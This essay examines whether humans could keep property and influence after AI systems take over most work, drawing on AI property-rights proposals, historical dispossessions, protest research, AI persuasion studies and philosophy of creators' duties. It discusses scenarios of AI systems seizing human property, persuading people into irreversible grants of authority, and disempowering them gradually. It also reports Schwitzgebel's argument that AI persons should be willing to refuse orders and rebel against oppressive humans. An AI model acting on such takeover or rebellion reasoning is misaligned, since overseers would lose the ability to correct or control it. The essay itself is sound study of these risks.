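Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would have their own reasons to respect human property if they owned property themselves. He would let AI systems with lasting goals earn wages, make contracts, and own land and shares. They would then have something to lose if people stopped trusting property law.

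Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then worry about being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

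On this view, humans could keep their property under AI even if they were neither useful nor strong. Suppose the most capable AI systems propose taking everything humans own. Weak systems can see that better models will one day make them obsolete too, and that they could then lose their own savings in the same way, so they have reason to object. Even systems that expect to remain the most capable might hold back, because the others could stop working for them. Humans also wouldn't need to understand the AI economy to keep their property. Amazon doesn't seize the property of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he doesn't understand its software or corporate structure.

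*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, makes a related proposal that AI systems be allowed to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The aim is for humans and AI systems to make a long series of small, profitable deals, which both would lose by fighting. The article argues that giving AI systems the protection from needless harm that people have given some animals would have little effect on human safety. According to Assadi, Salib and Goldstein's proposal assumes that AI systems would still want to buy human labour, while his own would work even if humans lived entirely on rents and dividends.

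That makes it one of the few proposals that could still work after the handover. If Assadi is right, the strong might be deterred from withdrawing the permission by which Hume's creatures held their possessions, because of how other strong parties would react. Humans would then have leverage without any strength of their own, but they could not restore that leverage if the AI systems stopped taking one another's reactions into account.

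Filan doubted that AI systems would worry in this way, because they could draw an obvious line between owners who do something useful and owners who do nothing, and take property only from those who do nothing. Assadi answered that every AI system might expect to end up doing nothing useful. Filan also asked why the same reasoning doesn't protect pigs. If treating the weak badly sets a dangerous precedent, people who expect to live under powerful AI systems should be giving up meat, yet most people who work on AI risk still eat it. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this and that animals don't respect one another's lives either, though he added that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again.

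The pig example is a serious problem for the argument because people who understand the precedent, and have time to act on it, mostly ignore it. But pigs have never owned anything, so eating them doesn't make anyone's house or savings less secure. Taking land from a registered human owner would threaten other owners more directly.

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5 to 10% even if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI system, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and could take everything without needing anyone else's trust.

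The proposal also protects only people who own something. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans without wages would not be economically powerless, because they would still own capital that earned a good income. But it concedes that this applies to only "a small fraction of" them. Everyone else would depend on the state or on the owners' generosity.

### How the aristocracy lost its power

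Owners can also lose their power without anyone stealing from them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans to the landed aristocrats of Europe, who controlled politics and most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began. They were in the best position to make the huge investments that factories and railways required. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, in many countries peacefully.

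This happened partly because capital changed. Landowners understood farms, but the new fortunes came from mills and railways, and often went to newcomers who started with one small factory and reinvested the profits. Landowners couldn't have solved this by buying a share of everything, because the fastest-growing firms are often new and closed to outside investors. Shareholders also know much less about a firm than its managers do. In an AI economy, the managers would be AI systems working too fast for their human shareholders to follow.

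If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, their share halves after about 69 rounds, or after about seven if they lose 10% each time. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* estimates that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value, so their share could shrink much faster than in either case. Assadi, too, expects AI systems to own most property eventually, whatever humans do.

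Humans could still become richer as their share shrank, which would be relative disempowerment. The comparison with aristocrats supports this claim less well than the claim that humans would lose power. Aristocrats who lost their rents could marry industrialists, become bankers or join the civil service, and their children could do any job that other people's children could. Society still needed human work, including theirs. Humans who lost their investments in an AI economy would have no such fallback.

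### When weak owners lost their land

Conquest and colonisation are harder tests, because the owners couldn't defend themselves. Assadi argues that people exaggerate how often conquerors took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. In his interview with Filan, he also said the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

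These cases give people whom nobody needs little reason to expect similar treatment. Assadi himself says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to govern, and the Mongols spared farmers who could pay taxes. If the farmers had produced nothing, the adviser would have had no argument against turning their land into pasture.

Assadi accepts that the colonisers in nineteenth-century Tasmania probably did gain by taking everything. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of any Tasmanian authority that could negotiate, and the lack of any history of shared property rules between the two peoples. The Tasmanians had language just as the colonists did, so being able to communicate was not enough to get them a deal.

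The Cherokees had much more of what optimists recommend. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land while settlers took the rest through half-forced sales. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, and they had treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the federal government still removed the Cherokees to what is now Oklahoma.

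Assadi calls the removal irrational as well as wrong, because it taught tribes further west not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. He may be right that later wars cost more, but that prospect didn't protect the Cherokees. Jefferson's policy, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, would still have taken most of their land. AI systems that fear setting a precedent might therefore stop short of taking everything but could still take a great deal.

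Settlers were seizing Cherokee land before the removal, and the government failed to stop them. Filan worried about something similar with AI. Each system might have only a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property, but one attempt could make the next more likely. With 200 such systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. Assadi hopes the other systems would police the offender to protect their own property.

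White Americans had little reason to do that for the Cherokees. They could trust the government to respect their own land even as it took Cherokee land, because they decided by race whose land was protected. Assadi's argument depends on AI systems being less sure of their position. An AI system that expects to become obsolete might see what happens to human owners as an example of what could happen to it. But if it thinks of them simply as humans, it can take their land without worrying about its own.

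## Does protest work when the protesters are not needed?

As well as going to court, the Cherokees sent Congress a petition in 1838 against the removal treaty, with more than 15,000 names on it, which was most of the nation. Soldiers began rounding people up that May. The petition had made clear what the Cherokees wanted, but settlers wanted their land and had little use for their labour, so the Cherokees had almost nothing to withhold. AI systems, or governments that run on AI, might respond to human protest in the same way once they no longer need people.

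### Speech with and without a threat

When the boiler breaks in a block of rented flats, a tenant can tell the landlord and add that the old man on the third floor is ill from the cold. She can also call a meeting where her neighbours might agree to stop paying rent until the boiler works again. She would then be using speech to inform, appeal to conscience, coordinate people and threaten to withhold something.

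Protest can inform, appeal, coordinate or threaten, and only the threat requires leverage. If the heating breaks in a block of flats, telling the landlord is enough if he cares about the tenants or worries about frozen pipes. An appeal can move a landlord with a conscience even if he could replace the tenants immediately. Coordination helps people without leverage look after one another, for instance by sharing heaters, but it puts pressure on the landlord only if the people coordinating pay rent or have allies he needs.

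Rulers may want to hear complaints but still fear collective action. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected Chinese social media posts before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. They report that censors generally left even vicious criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together for collective action, including some that supported the government. Complaints can help a central government find out which local officials are corrupt. An AI-run state could similarly handle complaints very well, and act on much of what it learned, while preventing the complainants from organising.

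### Why rulers conceded rights

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly to explain how rulers' dependence on their people led to rights. Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers needed money and men for their wars and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Charles I of England, for example, ruled without Parliament for eleven years, but had to call it in 1640 when he needed money to fight the Scots. The next year he had to accept a law requiring Parliament to meet at least every three years.

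Later states needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. According to Kulveit and colleagues, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations. Governments also depend on most people paying taxes and obeying laws without being forced.

An imaginary strike shows how much leverage people could lose if AI systems took over most of the work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a day, and everyone stops work to demand pensions that would cost the state 2 units a day. The state thinks the strikers will run out of food in 30 days.

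| | People do 60% of the work | People do 5% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost on each day of the strike | 60 units | 5 units |
| Output lost if the state waits 30 days | 1,800 units | 150 units |
| Days of pensions that the same output would pay for | 900 | 75 |
| Extra work AI systems must do to replace the strikers | 150% more | About 5% more |

When people do most of the work, waiting out a protest costs the state as much as two and a half years of pensions, so it has a good reason to settle. When they do only 5% of the work, waiting costs as much as two and a half months of pensions. The state may not have to wait at all, because AI systems that already do 95% of the work could probably do the rest.

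The table assumes that each worker matters about equally, but a few people in the right jobs can do much more damage than others. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) describes how hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike in February 2020 because the government would not close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government then closed all but three border checkpoints. People might hold a few such jobs long after AI systems have taken over most other work, but a successful strike would show the government or employer which job to automate next.

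People might also be able to withhold information, not just labour. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain as groups over the information that AI companies use. They would have to bargain collectively because information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes the price of any one person's contribution towards zero. This could give people some leverage even if nobody wanted to hire them, but only while AI systems still needed new information from humans.

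### What happens in states that live on oil

In political science, a *rentier state* is one that gets most of its income from sources such as oil and relies little on taxing its citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare such states to a future government funded by taxing AI. They want governments to pass a tax on AI use soon, while governments still have an incentive to look after citizens. They assume that oil money makes governments neglect their people, but the evidence for this is mixed.

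Michael Ross made the best-known statistical case in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). In data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he adjusted for differences such as income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Comparisons between countries can mislead, since a monarchy like Saudi Arabia might have stayed undemocratic without oil.

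Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only around the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and kept more of the revenue. That timing fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since oil can't free a government from relying on taxpayers while foreigners take most of the profit. Norway, an encouraging exception, was already a well-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. But its government continued to depend on Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

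Even the most oil-dependent governments have needed some of their people. In 1978 striking oil workers cut Iran's output by more than half, which helped to bring down the Shah. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through neighbouring countries, Saudi Arabia's rulers announced about $130 billion of extra spending, much of it on housing and jobs, presumably because they feared their own citizens. A government with AI income and automated police would have less to fear, so oil states may be too optimistic a guide to how it would treat its citizens.

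### What protest movements have achieved

Chenoweth counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to bring down a national government or win territorial independence. Scholars generally call such a campaign a success if it reaches its goal within a year of its peak. By this standard, about 51% of the completed nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

Other researchers have questioned the comparison between unarmed and armed movements. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined the book in which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan first made the case for nonviolence. They found that the book misreported some results and that its conclusion does not survive modest changes to the statistical methods. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the book's results but discussed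 how researchers may have overlooked some campaigns. If they missed movements that governments crushed before anyone outside heard of them, the reported success rates are too high. For disempowered humans, though, why any of these movements win matters more than whether unarmed ones do better.

Chenoweth argues that large movements work by getting people to stop cooperating with the government. Serbian security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. White business owners in South Africa came out against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions, and professional associations helped bring down Sudan's president in 2019. Levine, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports the book's finding that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns persuaded members of the security forces to change sides or disobey. A large and varied movement is more likely to include people the security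 forces know, such as a cousin or old schoolfriend. Research by Chenoweth and others suggests that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010, while only 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded since then. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date the start of the decline to 2001. The *Nonviolent Action Lab* at Harvard's Ash Center estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, though these are a narrower group than the campaigns Chenoweth studies.

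Regimes may have become better at withstanding protest by keeping elites loyal and dividing their opponents, as Chenoweth suggested in an earlier analysis described by Waging Nonviolence (2017). By 2020 Chenoweth put more of the blame on the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on marches and less on strikes. They also used social media, which drew crowds quickly but made police surveillance easier. More movements also had violent fringes.

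Some protest movements still win, and if the failures are mostly the movements' own fault, they can improve. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* lists South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh as recent successes, and *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, by Chenoweth and Matthew Cebul, describes young protesters bringing down governments in 2025. But however well people organised, strikes and defections would become less effective as AI systems replaced workers and police.

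### When the police cannot change sides

Human soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. According to Kulveit and colleagues, they also keep a government from treating the population too badly, because they come from that population and might overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken both limits on the government, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began.

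Governments already use force against most unarmed campaigns. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met with some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Between 1955 and 2013, 23% of nonviolent campaigns met with mass killings, compared with 68% of violent ones. One reason may be that officers are more reluctant to massacre unarmed people than to fight rebels, a reluctance machines would have only if somebody had built it into them.

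Bahrain may be the closest existing case. Its rulers recruited many of their police abroad, including from Pakistan, so the officers sent against the protesters in 2011 had few relatives or neighbours among them. The government crushed the uprising. Saudi Arabia also sent troops, and one small kingdom is too little evidence for a general conclusion, but the protesters had much less chance than the Serbs of winning over the security forces.

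Protesters facing automated police could still appeal to the humans who gave the orders, if there were any. They could also ask foreign governments for help, although Chenoweth thinks outside support has historically mattered much less than mass participation and defections. The police systems themselves might refuse to shoot if their designers had trained them to disobey unlawful orders. But a thousand robots running the same software would probably all refuse or all obey, whereas human officers decide separately, and each refusal makes the next one easier.

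### Winning by appeal and alliance

People with little economic leverage sometimes win. In 1973 the United States banned discrimination against disabled people in programmes that received federal money, but the ban had little effect until the government issued detailed rules, which officials kept delaying. In April 1977 disabled protesters occupied a federal office building in San Francisco. More than a hundred stayed for over three weeks, many without their usual medicines or carers. When officials cut off the telephones, deaf protesters used sign language to pass messages through the windows to people outside.

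A strike would have achieved little, because employers refused to hire many disabled people. The protesters relied on allies. The Black Panthers brought hot meals every day, and a machinists' union helped a delegation get around Washington. The government signed the rules on 28 April, without significant changes.

This is good evidence that appeals can succeed when the people making them have little to withhold. However, the officials worked for an elected government that had promised to act, and if police had dragged people out of wheelchairs, television viewers would have seen it. The protesters got their leverage from voters and unions, while humans after the handover could get it only from AI systems.

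Australia's Indigenous people needed allies even more, because they made up a small percentage of the population. After a long campaign by Indigenous activists and their white supporters, almost 91% of voters agreed in a 1967 referendum to let the federal government make laws for Indigenous people and to count them in the national population. The change required almost no sacrifice from voters, and their regard for Indigenous people was enough to win it. That regard was not enough in 2023, when about 60% voted against creating a permanent Indigenous body that could advise parliament but not overrule it.

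Audiences may also care who is protesting. Borbáth and Dollbaum describe a 2022 study by Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often when excluded ethnic minorities run them. If people discount peaceful protest by other humans from an excluded group, AI systems might discount protest by humans in general, although they might not share human prejudices.

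### Animals protest too

Animals also object to how people treat them. When researchers offered chickens feed with and without a painkiller, lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did. In January 1998, two young pigs escaped from a slaughterhouse in Malmesbury, England, swam across a river and stayed free for about a week. Newspapers named them the Tamworth Two. The *Daily Mail* bought them, and they spent the rest of their lives in safety. The British public kept eating pork even though it easily understood what the pigs wanted.

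The philosopher Eva Meijer argues in *When Animals Speak* (2019) that animals communicate with people all the time and that their resistance can be political. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that people who know domesticated animals well can learn what the animals want, and should treat them as fellow citizens whose preferences count. If these writers are right, animals suffer more from people ignoring them than from being unable to express themselves. AI systems could likewise ignore humans even if they understood every word humans said.

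Humans can still use language to warn each other and organise, whereas the Tamworth Two could not warn pigs on other farms or plan a mass escape. People can also say what they want, while campaigners for hens have to work out from experiments whether the birds would rather have more space or somewhere to dust-bathe. And people can warn of a harm before it happens, and tell a proxy that it has misunderstood them.

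### Could humans tell a far superior mind what they want?

Even an obedient AI system might find people's instructions hard to use. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve the ants' own ideas of what matters. In one of his stories, humans spear anteaters and build bridges for ant colonies. But the ants have no concept of infectious disease, so the humans never study it, and colonies collapse when ants start dying for no obvious reason.

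The results are no better when the humans have more freedom. In another story, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies, where some anteaters eat many ants before the humans spear them. In the last story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand, and concludes that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

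Conitzer thinks people would face the same difficulty with an AI system that was as far beyond them as they are beyond ants. It would have options that no human had imagined and that human concepts hardly fit. This is a strong objection to the idea that people could direct such a system in detail, but they might do better at complaining about its effects. A patient who knows nothing about pharmacology can tell her doctor that the new pills make her dizzy. If Conitzer's ants could talk, they could tell the Council that colonies were dying or that anteaters were turning up more often, and that they would rather stay at home.

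But people can complain only about harms they notice. Ants that had never heard of other planets could not object to being confined to this one, and people might discover a slow-acting poison too late. Conitzer also assumes for the sake of argument that the AI system is willing to serve. He considers that AI might not get so far ahead, and that people could then still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He doubts anyone could be confident of this, since even quantum physics seems near the limits of what humans can grasp.

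### Talking people into consent

Language also makes humans vulnerable in a way that animals are not. In Zagorac's example, the spaceship travellers moved the planet's inhabitants by force because the inhabitants refused to leave. More persuasive travellers would not have needed force. AI systems might similarly talk people into accepting terms that they would otherwise have rejected. People's consent would then be weak evidence that those terms were good for them.

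AI systems are already more persuasive than most humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and earned bonuses for changing minds. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than they did.

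The advantage seems to come from how much information AI systems can deliver. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When an AI system had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Persuasion depended more closely on how many checkable claims a persuader made than on how many accurate ones, and people were very bad at telling when a partner gave them false information. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

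AI systems may be less persuasive to people who have not agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The subject is relevant here because disempowered people might have to live on such an income. After eight weeks, the chatbots' arguments had shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted support by 21 points.

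The hidden campaign failed partly because people seldom discussed anything relevant. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. The rest usually saw only a few sentences about it, and people who had more of these conversations did not change their minds more. On average, the group also rated its chatbot as slightly more biased than other users rated theirs and was less willing to keep using it.

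Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much influence, and would then risk losing customers and attracting regulators. That risk protects people who can switch to another chatbot and have a government willing to regulate. It would protect them less if AI systems provided most of their news, advice and companionship, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, because the systems would have many more chances to influence people, who would have fewer alternatives.

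The effect of the AI conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. An AI system that needed people's continuing approval would therefore have to keep persuading them, and neither team tested whether repeated open persuasion keeps working. But some decisions need approval only once, so a temporary effect could be enough. For example, people might vote to give AI systems authority that they could never take back.

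## Does having built the systems help?

If AI systems come to hold power, humans will have trained them, or at least trained the systems that designed them. Pigs, by contrast, had no say in how humans evolved, and people born in 2150 cannot choose what their ancestors value. If an early mammal had been able to give the ancestors of humans a lasting horror of cages, farmed animals would probably live very differently today.

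Humans might also have a moral claim on the systems because they built them, like the claim parents may have on their grown children. But having built them could put humans in danger, because people who have built one powerful AI system might build a rival to it.

### What the makers can still decide

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He wants a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. It would also slow development at the frontier and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day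 wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

On the day Amodei published this, 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants countries to agree on four guardrails during Britain's G20 presidency next year (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first, which would rule out a handover for as long as it held, is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

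Nobody has passed Amodei's law or signed Burnham's agreement, so they are little evidence that humans will use their influence well, though they are better evidence that humans still have some. Even Amodei's critics assume that humans have influence. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Competition like this limits AI's makers, because a company or country that is free to slow down may still believe that doing so would let a rival get ahead.

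Developers also have only partial control over what a system will be like. Rather than writing a model's goals directly, they run a process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well, and then test it to find out what they have made. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham from the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute, who say there are no known methods for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Developers have roughly the influence of a dog breeder, who can make a calm litter more likely by choosing calm parents but may still get some puppies that bite.

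Even makers who got exactly what they specified might have specified the wrong thing, as the ants did in a story by Conitzer in which their human servants never studied disease. In another of his stories, the ants forbid humans to interfere with the ants' way of life but otherwise leave them free to act. The humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, guarding them against new diseases and starting to deal with meteorites and volcanoes. The ants stay on Earth and never learn that there are other planets.

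Conitzer has doubts about this arrangement because it commits a whole universe to protecting one species and rules out changes the ants might have liked. But hens would be much better off under a similar one. The ants in the story have no leverage and can tell the humans almost nothing. They are safe because the humans care about them, as a result of what the ants did earlier. If people could do the same with AI systems, the regard they built in would last beyond the handover, as would any mistake in the design. Hume's powerless creatures could only hope for such regard.

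### How few people are makers

Burnham pressed Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. If the head of a government has to ask three executives how worried he should be, the average voter has little say in the decisions. Kaye reports in *Britain must shape AI future* that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, has warned that the country could be at the "mercy and whim" of a future that others had shaped.

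Most people have helped to build AI only indirectly. They may have written some of the text that models learn from, or paid for a subscription. They can influence AI companies as voters and customers, which is more than animals or future people can do, but they don't choose a model's goals.

People who can build AI have more influence, because AI companies need them and compete to hire them. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This influence may not last as AI systems do more of the building. According to the Security Institute's letter, OpenAI valued the work its AI research agents did in September 2026 at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. As this share of the work grows, even the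 engineers at these companies have a smaller part in making the systems.

### What a created mind might owe

Theologians have long argued about what the created owe their creator. Brecka (2025) points out in *Creatures and creators* that building an artificial general intelligence would bring humans closer than ever to God's position as a creator. Some people think that humans owe God worship, obedience and gratitude for making them, and one tradition gives God something like a property right in the world. A creator might also owe its creatures love, or protection from evil.

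Brecka suggests testing these views by putting humans in the creator's place. Someone who thinks an AI system would have no duty to worship humanity has some reason to doubt that God deserves worship for creating people. Conversely, someone who is sure that creation earns worship may have to accept that AI systems would owe it to humans. Brecka does not say which conclusion to draw. The first seems much easier to believe, and if it is right, making something does not entitle the maker to much. Any claim humans had on AI systems would then have to come from something more specific, such as what they had given the systems or why.

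Any debt that AI systems owe the people who built them might resemble what grown children owe their parents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* sets out several theories of what children owe. In the simplest, they owe back whatever their parents spent on them. On this view, an AI system that had earned its developer more than it cost would already have repaid its debt, and it would have owed that debt to a company, not to humanity.

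Jane English argued that children should help their parents as they would help friends, rather than to repay a debt, and for as long as both sides keep up a loving relationship. Simon Keller objected that this makes the duty too easy to escape, because growing apart from good parents doesn't excuse neglecting them. His objection matters even more for disempowered humans because, if English is right, AI systems could end their obligations to people by losing interest in them.

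Gratitude lasts longer, but whether it is owed depends on the benefactor's motive. Fred Berger argued that people owe gratitude for goodwill and not simply for benefits. If parents pay for an expensive education only to keep up the family's social standing, the child may feel grateful but doesn't owe them gratitude. Companies build AI systems mainly to do work that customers will pay for. Berger also held that gratitude can never require people to give up control of their own lives. So even an AI system that owed humans a great deal might owe them help but not obedience.

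Keller's own theory gives humans the strongest case. He thinks parents and children can give each other *special goods*, benefits that a person can get from almost nobody else. In his view, a child should provide such a good if the parent needs it, the child can provide it, and the parent has given the child special goods. In absolute disempowerment, people would need food and land that only AI systems could supply. Humans would also have given the first AI systems their existence and training, which nobody else could have done. Keller's conditions would therefore seem to hold for as long as people were in need, whatever the developers' motives.

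However, Keller limits these duties to relationships in which both sides give something, and disempowered humans might have nothing left to give. Brynn Welch objects to this limit with the case of a wealthy woman whose mother has dementia. It would be callous of the daughter to stop paying for care because her mother no longer contributes to the relationship. Welch combines Keller's theory with gratitude, so that what the parent deserves also counts. The mother deserves no less for being ill, but a father who disowned his son without good reason arguably deserves less. If Welch is right, humans could strengthen their claim by treating AI systems decently while humans are still in charge, assuming the systems have any welfare to protect.

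An AI system with no welfare hasn't benefited from anything its makers did, so on most of these theories it owes them nothing. If it does have welfare, then people have created, for their own use, a being that matters morally, and they may owe it something instead.

### What the makers might owe

An AI system might owe gratitude to the people who built it even though it never asked to exist. Children never asked to exist either, and Jeffrey Blustein argues that people may owe gratitude for benefits they did not request. This seems right, since many duties arise without anyone's agreement, such as the duty to help a drowning toddler when no one else is nearby.

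The makers' purposes are harder to defend. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) argues that making a person to serve our purposes treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is for the person to live their own free life. That last claim seems too strong, because parents who have a child hoping it will be happy also have a purpose for it. But few companies will be able to say they built their systems for the systems' own sake.

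Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine someone who builds a robot with a fully human mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, the owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects, the owner calls it an ingrate and says it should be thankful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this with a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. The boy had eight happy years that he would not otherwise have had, and he may in some sense owe his parents his existence, but they have no right to take the rest of his life.

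Schwitzgebel and Garza then argue the reverse, that anyone who creates a being like this and chooses what it will be like is responsible for how its life goes, and so owes it more than they would owe a human stranger.

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by building systems that love to serve. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that this would still wrong AI systems that have moral status, meaning they matter for their own sake. A servant that wants to vacuum only because somebody wants a clean room has no desires of its own to live by, and it has the desires it does because they suit its creator. One reply is that the servant has no complaint, since it enjoys its life and would not otherwise have existed. Bales answers with a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. That seems wrong even if the child's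 life is better than no life.

*Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) goes further. Schwitzgebel agrees that a hostile superintelligence could be catastrophic, and perhaps even cause human extinction. But if AI systems ever have humanlike conscious lives, he thinks their makers must give them self-respect, which includes being ready to refuse orders and to rebel if humans oppress them badly enough. As an example of what not to build, he gives Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, an artificial friend who wants nothing except the good of the girl she belongs to.

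If Schwitzgebel is right, humans cannot make full use of both their influence over AI systems and their moral claim on them. A system like Klara might be the safest kind to live under, if anyone could build one reliably, but humans who built it would give up much of their right to its gratitude. Bales leaves room for a compromise, since he does not object to an AI system that serves people to some extent, as long as it has other interests and can reconsider its goals. He also suspects that creators can choose a being's goals without wronging it if they choose them for its own flourishing. Good parents raise a considerate child in much the same way. But considerate children sometimes change their minds about their parents, and if an AI system did the same after the handover, humans could do nothing about it.

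### Whether the systems would honour a debt

People often fail to meet their obligations, even to their parents. Since 1995 Singapore has let people aged 60 and over who cannot support themselves apply for a legal order making their children pay. Evolution, upbringing and public opinion already encouraged children to support their parents, but the government thought some would do so only if a court ordered it. After the handover, humans could get a court order against an AI system only if other AI systems were willing to issue and enforce it.

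AI systems might not even have the impulse that most children have to look after their parents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that most mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. Humans probably became one of those species because of how early humans lived. Children stayed with their families for a long time and could help raise their siblings, and grandparents passed on knowledge that kept their grandchildren alive. Families that cared for their old members therefore left more descendants. Nothing similar has happened to AI systems.

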